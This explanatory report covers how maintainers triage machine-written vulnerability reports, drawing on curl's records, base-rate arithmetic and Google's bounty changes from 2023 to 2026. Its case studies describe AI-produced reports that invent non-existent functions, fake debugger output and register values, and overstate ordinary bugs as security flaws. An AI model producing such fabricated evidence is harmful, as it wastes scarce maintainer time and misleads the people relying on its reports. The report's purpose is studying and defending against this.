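# Verifying and scoring machine-generated vulnerability reports

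## What a vulnerability report claims and how it is checked

A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do what a program's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or taking over a machine across a network. Software projects learn of many vulnerabilities from outsiders, who usually send a private written report of a suspected flaw so that the project can fix it before anyone exploits it. The project's maintainers, the people responsible for the software, receive the report and approve the fix. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, have few maintainers. In a talk reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, founder of the curl project, put the median number per project at one.

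Language models have made vulnerability reports quick to write, but checking them is still slow. The recipient has to decide whether the flaw is real, whether it affects security and how severe it is. Companies that run bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports) face the same decisions, as do AI developers whose models now find hundreds of flaws.

### From submission to advisory

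curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over networks. Its maintainers publish every vulnerability report once they have dealt with it, so outsiders can follow a case from end to end. On 11 August 2025 they received one from Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, about the way curl handles cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store with a visitor. A site can mark a cookie as secure, and the unencrypted version of the same site should then have no power to replace it. As the maintainers explain in their advisory, curl's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), a mistake in comparing paths made curl read past the end of a small block of memory. Depending on what happened to lie there, curl either crashed or let the unencrypted site overwrite the secure cookie.

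The report arrived on HackerOne, a commercial platform where only the reporter and curl's security team could read it. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the steps that follow. Someone answers the reporter, on average within the first hour. The team, seven experienced maintainers at the time, then examines the claims. This first examination, which security teams call triage, takes from hours to several days and usually involves several of the maintainers. Most reports end there. Some describe ordinary bugs, which the team moves to the public bug tracker. If a report may have merit, the team questions the reporter and runs any test code that came with it. The team accepts a small fraction of reports. For these, it works with the reporter to determine exactly what triggers the flaw and what it can lead to, agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and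 write a first patch. Writing the patch also helps them check that they have understood the problem.

Five days after Big Sleep's report, the curl team reserved an identifier for the flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a standard name. The team rated the flaw low. It usually added fixes for low and medium flaws to the public code without mentioning security, and held back fixes for more serious flaws until about 48 hours before a release. On 5 September it notified the makers of open-source operating systems, who ship their own copies of curl. On 10 September it released version 8.16.0 with the fix and published the security advisory, a public notice that explains the flaw, lists the affected versions and credits the finder. The CVE record, curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), followed two days later.

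The advisory originally listed every version from 7.31.0 onwards as affected, but by September 2026 the maintainers had narrowed this to versions from 8.13.0 onwards. On the day that record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own rating of 7.5 out of 10 (High), whereas curl's team had rated the vulnerability Low. CISA scored the crash but counted no damage to the cookie.

The way reports are submitted to curl has also changed. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* as of late November 2026, the project pays no rewards and asks reporters to file low- and medium-severity issues directly in the public tracker. Big Sleep's cookie report would probably be public from the start today.

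### What the triager has to decide

A triager has to determine whether the failure happens, whether it breaks one of the project's own security rules, whether somebody already knows about it, and how severe it is. Each question needs its own evidence, and a report can be right about one and wrong about another.

*Security bugs*, the developers' instructions for reporting vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), requires a way to trigger the problem and a way to confirm that it occurred. Both must be in a form that developers can read, such as source code or a script. Under these instructions, an issue that nobody can reproduce is not a security bug. That definition is too strong, since some failures depend on rare timing and are hard to repeat, but it is a clear and easy way to decide who has the burden of proof. An older copy of the page has the same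 rule and no guidance on AI.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an authorised organisation to have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability before it issues a CVE identifier. If the organisation cannot decide after an honest effort, it should lean towards issuing one. A CVE record therefore shows that an authorised organisation found the claim credible, but not that anyone there saw the failure happen. The issuer can withdraw the record later if the vulnerability turns out not to exist.

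Whether a failure breaks a security rule depends on what the project has promised. curl's maintainers, for example, publish a list of real bugs that they do not treat as vulnerabilities. One is the busy-loop, in which some condition makes curl loop at full processor load until a timeout ends it. The maintainers call this "a nasty bug" and will fix it. But a legitimate transfer can also fully load the processor, and applications that use curl must already cope with that, so an attacker who triggers the loop gains very little.

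*not a security issue* (2026), an essay on how projects should write such lists, uses documentation to distinguish ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities. If a function throws an exception where the manual promises an empty result, that is an ordinary bug. But if the manual promises that a function neutralises HTML code in its input and it does not, that is a vulnerability, because somebody may have relied on the promise for safety. AI scanners constantly flag mismatches between manual and code, but the mismatch alone does not show which kind it is.

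The Linux kernel developers have a longer list in their threat model, which states what the kernel does and does not protect against. They exclude bugs that appear only when someone mounts a corrupted disk image, since mounting a disk already requires administrator privileges. In *Documentation*, the message that proposed this text, Tarreau (2026) wrote that it was needed because automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, most of which should have been filed as regular bugs. A model that has not read these rules can describe a kernel bug accurately and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability. The developers now tell reporters to have their AI tools read the threat model first.

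A report can also be accurate but describe a bug that is already known or fixed. A significant share of the reports sent to the Linux kernel's security team concern bugs that are already fixed, so the team insists on an exact version number. AI tools have added to the duplicates because several researchers with similar tools find the same bug, often on the same day. The team therefore tells anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public but withhold the reproducer. *Adventures in Nodeland* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, telling a conference in May 2026 that private lists make the duplication worse because reporters cannot see each other's reports. Valsorda (2026) goes further and questions the bargain behind private reporting, in which maintainers gave reporters prompt attention in return for a scarce insight and silence until a fix was ready. The insight is no longer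 scarce once attackers and maintainers can run the same models.

Searching public records does not always establish whether a flaw is new. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model errors, notes that projects fix many security flaws silently, with no CVE record and often no advisory. A model can report one of these flaws as new, and no public entry will show that it was already fixed.

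Severity is the least mechanical of the four judgments. curl's team reserves Critical for flaws that let a remote attacker with no login take over a system in a common configuration, and uses Low for flaws that are very hard or unlikely to trigger. It refuses to assign numerical scores, including those from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which CISA used for the cookie flaw. In the five years or so before September 2025, the team rated only two of about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities above medium. curl then paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, and according to Stenberg, reporters labelled every report critical. Under the current policy, the severity the reporter supposes determines whether a report starts in public or in private, though reporters in doubt may start in private.

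### Reproducers, fuzzers and memory checkers

A reproducer is an input, test or small program that makes the reported failure happen again. A proof of concept is a reproducer that also shows a security effect. For the cookie flaw, a test that makes curl read past the end of the memory block would be a reproducer, and a demonstration that the secure cookie changes would be a proof of concept. People use the two terms loosely, and the "proof of concept" attached to a report often shows only a crash.

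Many reproducers come from fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and keeps the ones that make it fail. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer also track which code each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reached new code. Ding and colleagues note that they have trouble with code that runs only after an exact sequence of bytes, with deeply nested conditions, and with failures that need a particular arrangement of memory. A fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the code under test. A harness that a language model wrote badly may never reach the suspect code, and a run without failures is then no evidence that the code is safe.

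Many memory errors don't crash the program. A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer usually gets some value back and keeps running. To catch these errors, the compiler can build extra checks, called sanitizers, into a test copy of the program. They stop the program at the bad read and print its location in the code.

Sanitizer output from a run that the maintainer can repeat is strong evidence that the failure happens, but much weaker evidence of a vulnerability. The harness may call a library function in a way that the documentation forbids, and curl's maintainers will probably reject such a report as misuse. The failure may also require input that no outsider could supply. The output has to come from the maintainer's own run because a model can fabricate convincing output.

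### Why good writing stopped counting as evidence

Triagers used to be able to infer something about a report's quality from its prose alone. Ding and colleagues observe that clear, well-organised reports often came from people who had analysed the code carefully and could reproduce their findings. This was probably because such reports took effort to produce. In Brockmeier's account of Stenberg's talk, people before AI put a lot of time into finding something to report, and someone who had done no work would have struggled to write pages of coherent technical detail about an unfamiliar program. With a language model, people can produce that detail with almost no effort, whether or not they have found anything.

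Maintainers call the result AI slop. The survey separates it from the ordinary false positive, in which a rule-based scanner flags harmless code because its rule is too broad. Slop includes an argument that the reader has to follow to find the flaw. Stenberg's favourite example reached curl in May 2025 and described a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. It had a proof of concept, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

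The survey also cites a 2024 user study by Kabir and colleagues, in which readers favoured machine-written explanations for their clarity even when the explanations were wrong. That study tested answers to programming questions, so it supports the point about triage only by analogy. The survey's larger thesis, that language models merely continue text plausibly while experts reason about causes, has weaker support. Most of the studies in its comparison date from 2022 to 2025, and Big Sleep's cookie report held up when a sceptical team examined it. The point about fluency holds either way, because models write equally smooth reports whether or not they have found a flaw.

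Looking for signs of machine authorship is a poor substitute for checking a report's claims, because even a perfect detector would have rejected the cookie report. Stenberg lists several such signs, including too much politeness, perfect English, and capital letters on every word of the title. According to the survey, automated detectors do badly on vulnerability reports because human reporters also follow rigid templates.

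Ding and colleagues would rather measure how much of a claim has evidence under it. They propose a Deductive Coverage Score: split the claim into the *k* conditions that must all hold for it to be true, count those for which the report offers something concrete (a line of code, a specific input, a trace of the program running), and divide by *k*. A claim of memory corruption might need four conditions:

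- an outsider can supply the data;
- the data reaches the dangerous operation without an effective check;
- that operation can run in realistic circumstances;
- the memory block is too small for what arrives.

Evidence for three of the four conditions gives a score of 0.75. The score is the share of conditions with evidence, not the probability that the claim is true, since a single false condition makes the whole claim false. The definition doesn't require the evidence to be genuine, so the fake debugger session could have earned credit. The paper defines the score but reports no trial of it on real submissions. In practice, the score is useful as a checklist that shows the triager what to ask for next.

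### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a reported vulnerability that turns out not to be one. The busy-loop counts as one, even though it is a real bug and fixing it improved curl. Precision is the share of reports that are real vulnerabilities, so it depends on the project's rules as well as on the tool. Two projects with different exclusions could measure different precision for the same tool on the same kinds of bug.

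The time a project spends per real finding is the time it takes to check each report divided by the precision, the share of reports that are real. If each report takes two hours, 100 reports take 200 hours, which is 40 hours per real finding if 5 are real and 12.5 if 16 are. These assumed shares are close to Stenberg's estimates for curl, which were one real report in six in the past and one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. Two hours is a low assumption for curl, where a report usually occupies several people. If three maintainers each spend two hours, the 40 hours become 120.

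The obvious remedy is a filter, human or automatic, in front of the maintainers. How well it works depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real reports among those that come in. Take 1,000 reports of which 50 are real, and a filter that passes 90% of the real ones and stops 90% of the false ones. It passes 45 real reports and 95 of the 950 false ones, 140 in all:

precision after filtering = 45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

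About two in three of the reports that pass are still false, even though most people would call the filter 90% accurate. The filter is still well worth having, because maintainers spend 280 hours instead of 2,000, or about 6 hours per real finding.

If 160 of the 1,000 reports are real, the same filter's precision rises to 63%. At the original base rate, a filter that passed every real report and still stopped 90% of the false ones would reach only 34% precision. A filter that passed 90% of the real reports and stopped 99% of the false ones would reach about 83%. When real reports are rare, nearly all the gain in precision comes from rejecting false ones more reliably.

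The filter also rejects some real reports. In the original example, 5 of the 860 rejected reports are real, or one in 172. To estimate how many vulnerabilities the filter discards, a maintainer would have to check hundreds of rejected reports by hand to find even a few, which is the work the filter was meant to save.

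## The curl project's own records, 2024 to 2026

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019, and Stenberg has published counts of the incoming reports at intervals since then.

### The first machine-written reports

In January 2024, Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* described two reports that he took to be largely the work of chatbots. One arrived in autumn 2023, the day before curl was due to publish a high-severity vulnerability, and falsely claimed that the code changes for it had already leaked onto the internet. The reporter mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the text combined details of older curl flaws to describe the supposed leak. The team closed the report with little effort.

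The other report took most of a day. On 28 December 2023 somebody reported a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code, meaning that the code would write past the end of a block of memory. The report was in proper English, proposed a fix, and came from an account with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times and found no overflow. Nineteen minutes after starting, he asked the reporter where it was. He closed the report that afternoon, after several rounds of invented answers. He headed his discussion of this new kind of report "Better crap is worse", and wrote that rubbish reports had never been much of a problem before because the team could recognise them quickly.

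Stenberg (2026) examines a later example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for an October 2026 talk. The example is apparently the HTTP/3 report of May 2025, since it has the same non-existent function and faked debugger session. He adds that the crash does not happen and that the register contents are made up. Registers are small storage slots inside a processor, and a debugger prints their values when a program fails. Experts use these values to work out what went wrong, so a page of plausible ones looks like evidence of a real investigation.

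Some of these inventions are easier to expose than others. Anyone can search curl's source code for a function name in seconds. To refute the crash, a maintainer has to build the right version of curl, follow the reporter's setup and run the supplied test, and if nothing happens, the setup may still have been at fault. Nobody can check the debugger output by reading it, because it describes events that supposedly took place on the reporter's machine. A triager who looks up the function names first can therefore reject a report like this almost immediately. That check didn't help with the WebSocket report, which concerned real code.

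### From one in six to fewer than one in twenty

Stenberg's early counts are running totals. He gave one in the January 2024 post and another that October in *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024), which also put the rewards paid by then at $84,260. He published the next in April 2025, in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, under his username, bagder. The table lists these totals beside his later figures, which are rates for a single year.

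| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | 73 (15%) | not given | not given |
| April 2019 to April 2025 | 520 | 78 (15%) | 104 (20%) | 338 (65%) |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | not given | not given |
| 2026, before November | more than 1 a day by May | 15–16% (April) | about 43% | about 41% |

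The first three rows look stable partly because a few bad months barely change a total built up over six years. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the team received 43 reports and confirmed five, or 12%. In July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported that about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine. In January 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate since the start of 2025 below 5%, down from somewhat more than 15% in earlier years.

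AI slop, the usual explanation for this fall, can't account for all of it. In July 2025 Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as slop. Adding enough slop to the usual mix to reach that share would have lowered the confirmed rate only from 15% to 12%, so something else must have taken it down to 5%. One possible cause, described in Stenberg's July post, is what he calls human slop, equally worthless reports that the team often suspects but cannot prove were written by a machine. He later wondered whether researchers had already found the easy vulnerabilities in the bounty's first five years. At most, they had exhausted what they could find with the methods of the time, since by mid-November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty had produced from its start to July 2025.

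Very few people did the work of checking reports. Three or four members of the security team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report. Eight worthless reports had arrived in the week before the July post, which makes 12 to 96 hours of work in total. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he pointed out that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it.

People with good AI tools were finding real faults in curl during the same months, while the share of vulnerability reports that the team confirmed was at its lowest. Big Sleep's cookie report of August 2025 was, as far as Stenberg could tell, the first accurate vulnerability report that curl had received from an AI tool. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team a list of more than two hundred suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, a commercial code analyser. Stanislav Fort of the security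 company AISLE sent others. According to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025, the maintainers had by then worked through 809 such items and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. Most of these were small mistakes such as memory leaks and mixed-up variables, so the 15% is not comparable with the confirmed share of vulnerability reports.

### Declarations, bans and public ridicule

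The curl team tried to discourage careless reports before it stopped paying for reports altogether. Willison's *daniel stenberg* reproduces the team's May 2025 announcement that every reporter would have to state whether they had used AI. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood their own report. The team would also instantly ban anyone who sent slop.

Stenberg said in the talk that Brockmeier covered that the declaration worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use. This was to be expected, since admitting it brought extra questions. AI use was also the wrong thing to ask about, because it did not show that a report was invalid. Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. By October 2026 he could say that every one of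 the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent, so the team would now learn nothing from even a truthful answer.

Bans failed because a banned reporter can open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but this matters only to people who have built one up. For every account that left, there seemed to be many more.

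Public ridicule worked rather better. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, by Tsai, quotes the project's warning that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. Stenberg thought this worked to some degree, though not enough to stop the reports. Ridicule can only deter people who have heard about it and who care what the readers of Stenberg's posts think of them. It also harms some of the people it targets. In January 2026, a bug reporter Stenberg had mocked insisted, in a long discussion with him, that he had ruined their professional life. He doubted it, since he knew the person only by a hacker alias, but he conceded that such reporters are often ordinary people whom a chatbot has misled, and that one of them might be a teenager who had made a single mistake. He still supported public ridicule, with some restraint.

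People also urged him to charge a fee for submitting a report and refund it if the report was proper. He accepted that this would slow the influx of reports, but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money.

### The end of the bounty

The curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours at the start of the week that ended on 16 January 2026. Some described real bugs, which took a good while to deal with, but none described a vulnerability. The project had by then received twenty submissions in the new year, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 January 2026. Stenberg announced there that he planned to close the bounty by the end of the month to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, "AI generated or not". In its closure notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to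 avalanche of AI slop*, the project said bounties gave people too strong a reason to make up problems in bad faith.

The curl project stopped paying rewards on 31 January. At the same time, the team left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub, which hosts its code. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) lists what GitHub's reporting system lacked, including any way to publish rejected reports or to label reports as slop for later statistics.

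Eight reports arrived during the month when curl took reports through GitHub, and the team confirmed one. Stenberg did not know why the number had dropped. The lack of a reward might have discouraged people, or they might not have found the new address. The new address had already received some slop. New reports came in immediately when HackerOne reopened, and Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026 that people seemed to have been waiting for the inbox to open.

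### High volume, high quality

In *High-Quality Chaos*, a post of 22 April 2026, Stenberg reported that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and that the team was confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. A much larger share of the rest described real bugs. In *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026, he had given the average interval between reports as 20 hours.

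The share of reports that were real vulnerabilities about tripled, but the number that were not about doubled, so the team had more work. According to a post on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, the project received three or four reports a week in September 2025. With 5% of them real, the team would confirm one vulnerability about every six weeks and reject a little over three reports a week. At the later rate of one report every 20 hours, or 8.4 a week, with 15.5% real, it would confirm 1.3 vulnerabilities and reject about seven reports a week. Each confirmed vulnerability also needs a fix and an advisory. In late May, Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on this work, and his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours.

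The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Reports stayed infrequent in the first half of August. Stenberg thought an AI tool had grossly misled the researcher who sent one of them, and the team banned the researcher's account. He wrote in *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026 that the queue was long again and that most of the reports in it came from AISLE.

His October slides include September 2026 charts of the hours between reports and the shares of reports that were slop, ordinary bugs, confirmed vulnerabilities, and bugs or vulnerabilities combined. He sums up the period as one of high-quality reports in large volumes, with a slop rate that "stays low". In 2026, until November, ordinary bugs made up about 43% of reports. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly six in ten reports pointed to something worth fixing, compared with about one in three over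 the bounty's first six years. None of the charts covers duplicates, which Stenberg names as a separate problem. He thinks some detailed reports are too alike for humans to have written them independently.

The reports now often include a working reproducer, which used to be difficult to write but today takes "a prompt or two". They are also far too long; the longest in one December week was 736 lines. According to Stenberg, AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, but so are human reporters. Some tools now combine options in sequences that no real application would use, then present the odd result as a security flaw.

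Almost everything the team confirms is minor, but in October 2026 curl 8.23.0 was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first the team had rated High since 2023. Stenberg explains in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the team brought the release forward by several weeks because of the High-rated vulnerability. A project that had started to ignore AI-assisted reports would probably have missed that vulnerability.

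The team received about ten reports a day around the third week of October, which led it to adopt its current rule, effective 26 October, that low- and medium-severity reports are public from the start. According to Stenberg (2026) in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, more than 90% of past submissions had quickly turned out to be below High severity. A maintainer labels each public report "vuln:ASSESS" on arrival and later replaces the label with "vuln:NONE", "vuln:LOW" or "vuln:MEDIUM". Anyone may argue for a different verdict. Outsiders can now count the outcomes, at least for the less serious reports.

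The team also considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but decided it could not because another organisation would then issue the CVE identifiers through the CVE Program's appeals process. Instead, it has begun to set a higher bar for calling something a vulnerability.

### The Mythos scan and the OSS-Scanner batch

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public straight away. It planned to give selected companies and open-source projects access first. Stenberg signed up but never received access. Someone with access scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the results on 6 May. In his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg describes what happened to the five findings that the model had labelled "Confirmed security vulnerabilities".

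The security team examined the five findings for some hours. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation for programmers. The fourth was an ordinary bug, and the fifth was a low-severity vulnerability.

The model's label and the team's verdict were based on different tests. According to the scan report's method note, the model rechecked every candidate by reading the source code directly. This can show how the code behaves but not what the curl project has promised, and three of the five findings failed on the second point. That question did not arise for the roughly twenty other bugs the model listed, which it did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

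He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found more or deeper problems than earlier tools. His evidence is thin, as he partly acknowledges. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier faults were already gone when Mythos scanned the code. It was one scan of one unusually well-tested program, and nobody outside knows how skilfully the operator used the model. One success in five is also compatible with a wide range of underlying precision, from under 1% to about 70%.

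The scan's misses are more informative. curl 8.21.0, released in late June, had 18 CVEs, the most for any curl release, according to AISLE (2026). AISLE sells a competing analyser and credits itself with six of the CVEs, so it has an interest in emphasising the number. Some of the other 12 may have been reported to the curl team before the scan. Even so, a short list from a strong model clearly did not mean that curl had few vulnerabilities left.

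A larger batch followed in November. curl had enrolled in OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects on its own machines, and on 5 November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one automated email. The sender rated one of them medium and 44 low. The team's verdicts, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports, were as follows:

- five vulnerabilities, all low (11%);
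- 36 ordinary bugs (80%);
- three that were not even bugs;
- one that had the matter backwards, and whose suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Stenberg observes that 11% is below the year's average. With only 45 findings, this means little, since a rate of 15 or 16% would have produced seven vulnerabilities, and five is well within chance. The batch contained 36 bugs, compared with the 19 expected at the year's average of 43%. The additional bugs mostly took the place of worthless findings, of which there were only four. The batch was therefore very accurate at finding faults, with something to fix in 41 of 45 cases. The error was nearly always to call a bug a vulnerability, and the stricter standard the team was introducing at the time made that error more frequent.

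### Why the reports improved

curl stopped paying, changed its reporting platform twice and began to receive reports from better models, all within a few months of early 2026. The people who sent the reports changed as well.

The end of the bounty is the obvious explanation for the disappearance of slop, and the timing fits, but it cannot explain the increase in real findings. By the rough calculation above, the team was confirming about seven times as many vulnerabilities a week in April 2026 as in the previous autumn. Removing a reward may discourage people who have nothing to report, but it doesn't help anyone find a flaw. Slop can also increase without a bounty. After Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member described a sixfold or greater increase in such reports at a project that had never paid for any.

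Better models would explain both the real findings and why other projects saw the same change. In April, Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were seeing the trend, and people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed the trend were the most likely to answer. Still, it is very unlikely that all these projects closed a bounty in January, so bounty closures probably don't explain the whole trend.

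Some evidence also suggests that the recovery began while curl was still paying for reports. Stenberg wrote at the time that the team had confirmed one of six reports received in one December week and one of nine in another. Together that is 13%, close to the old rate, but two weeks are a tiny sample, and the seven failed reports in January came right after them.

The third possibility is that more careful people began sending the reports. Capable tools existed by August 2025, when the confirmed rate was still near its lowest, so the rate must have depended a good deal on who used them and whether they checked the output before sending it. Security companies now submit a large part of what curl receives. If AISLE sent most of the September queue, the confirmed rate for that queue largely measures the accuracy of AISLE's reports. Publicity also has an effect. AISLE says Stenberg's post about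 Mythos set off a wave of research on curl, although the improvement of March and April came before the post.

These causes also affect one another. Without a reward, the people who still report are more likely to be professionals with good tools, and a better model makes a careless reporter look careful, because the tool now builds and runs the reproducer that the reporter would once have skipped. Reporters rarely tell the team which model they used, so nobody could sort even a complete list of reports by tool. The team has also deliberately been stricter since the autumn about what counts as a vulnerability. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release and then decided that it was "just a bug". A fall in the confirmed rate from now on could therefore mean worse reports or stricter judging.

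A project that kept both its bounty and its platform through the spring of 2026 would make a useful comparison. If it also stopped receiving slop in March, the bounty probably mattered less than curl's maintainers believed when they ended theirs.

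## What bounty programmes now require as proof

In the spring of 2026, Google still paid for vulnerability reports, though curl no longer did. Between March and early May, Google changed what reporters had to send to its separate bounty programmes for its open-source code, the Chrome browser and Android. HackerOne, meanwhile, paused a shared fund that had rewarded people who found flaws in open-source projects. These decisions show what the people running the programmes thought would help, but it is harder to tell whether they were right. Google gave no counts of valid and invalid reports when it closed part of its open-source programme in October, and HackerOne gave none when it paused the fund.

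### Google's open-source programme

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program opened in August 2022. It covers code that Google publishes, including the programming language Go and the web framework Angular, and ranks projects in four tiers, from OT0 (flagship) to OT3 (low priority). Product vulnerabilities are flaws in the software itself, such as a file parser that corrupts memory, while supply-chain problems are flaws in how Google builds and ships it, such as a leaked password that would let a stranger publish a package.

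In March 2026 Google's engineers wrote that AI-generated reports were flooding its open-source bounty programme. Some contained invented details, and others described genuine coding errors that hardly affected security. According to *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026), Google then required anyone reporting memory corruption in the top two tiers to either reproduce the bug through an existing fuzz target in OSS-Fuzz or point to a patch that the project's maintainers had already merged. OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, and a fuzz target is another name for a harness.

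With an existing fuzz target, the reporter has to supply only an input. A triager runs the target on that input and sees whether it fails. Reports based on invented functions or faked debugger sessions fail this test, and the reporter can't produce a crash by writing a harness that misuses the library. The triager also runs familiar code on a stranger's data, which is safer than running a stranger's program. But an existing target reaches only part of a project's code, so a real flaw anywhere else fails the test. OSS-Fuzz also runs the same targets continuously, so it will find some of the reachable flaws on its own. Outside reporters probably add most in code that fuzzers rarely reach, where a language model can work out the necessary input from the source.

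A merged patch is weaker evidence because it shows only that the maintainers agreed to change something. They also merge fixes for ordinary bugs, which is what most of curl's OSS-Scanner findings turned out to be. Requiring a merged patch therefore removes most invented flaws but does little to reduce reports of genuine errors that hardly affect security, which was Google's other complaint. The project's maintainers also have to review the patch before Google's triagers see a valid report, and a public patch can reveal a flaw to attackers before users have the fix.

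In April Google stopped offering rewards or credit for product vulnerabilities in the two lower tiers. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in any tier. Google attributed this to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

Google has suspended only part of its open-source bug bounty and has set no end date, although Poireault describes the whole programme as suspended until 2027. Google still accepts supply-chain reports and is still handling everything it received before October. It may also accept reports of some flaws in Google Cloud code through a separate programme, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google has committed to an update in the first quarter, but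 has not promised to reopen the closed part in 2027.

The March rule did not solve the problem, and its narrow scope may be one reason. It covered only memory corruption, but product vulnerabilities also include insecure code examples in documentation and functions that fail to remove dangerous code from HTML. The rule also can't stop people from submitting reports without the required evidence, so a person or program still has to open each report to check for it. Without counts by category, nobody outside Google can tell whether the memory-corruption reports improved while the rest got worse.

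### The supposed ban on AI-written reports

CSO Online (2026) reported on 20 March that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to its open-source programme. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* repeated the claim in April.

In the sentence CSO Online quotes, Google asks for "higher-quality proof (like OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch)" in certain tiers, to filter out low-quality reports. This raised the standard of proof but did not ban AI-written reports. A report met the standard only if it had a working input, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The October closure is not a ban on AI either, since it also turns away careful people who work by hand.

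According to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026), Google's Chrome programme paid the security company XBOW a record $250,000 in October for a full-chain exploit, an attack that links several flaws to get through the browser's successive defences. XBOW's researchers had built it in six days with an OpenAI model.

### Chrome and Android

Google's changes to the Chrome programme that spring mostly concerned the form of reports. Google now prefers reports that are "concise, containing only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts" for checking the issue and sending it to the right team (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). Google explained that AI had made long write-ups effortless, and that its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes.

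According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google restructured the programme's rewards in August 2024 to encourage deeper research. By 2026 it could produce much of the explanation itself and wanted outsiders to provide evidence that the bug exists. A fluent report without that evidence now has little chance, because the triager no longer needs the prose. A reproducible crash still meets this requirement even if it barely matters for security.

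Google deals with those crashes mainly through the size of the reward. It cut the base payment for memory errors to $500 and multiplied it according to how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and how far they could exploit it. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports researchers' complaints that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google also withdrew the previous year's bonuses for flaws that let an attacker read and write memory at will or run code remotely.

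Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google reversed some of the cuts in October. The base payment rose to $2,000. Gangwar (2026) lists other payments in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, including $4,000 for controlled reads, in which the attacker chooses what memory the program reads, and for crashes in some of Chrome's more important processes. The most serious flaws in the new categories earn up to $20,000.

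Under this scale, reporters must demonstrate a flaw's severity to be paid for it. Merely labelling a flaw critical, as curl's reporters used to, earns nothing. The drawback is that a reporter who wants more than the base payment may have to build something close to a working attack. Google planned to release special versions of Chrome in which researchers could demonstrate memory leaks and similar problems, which should make some of this work easier.

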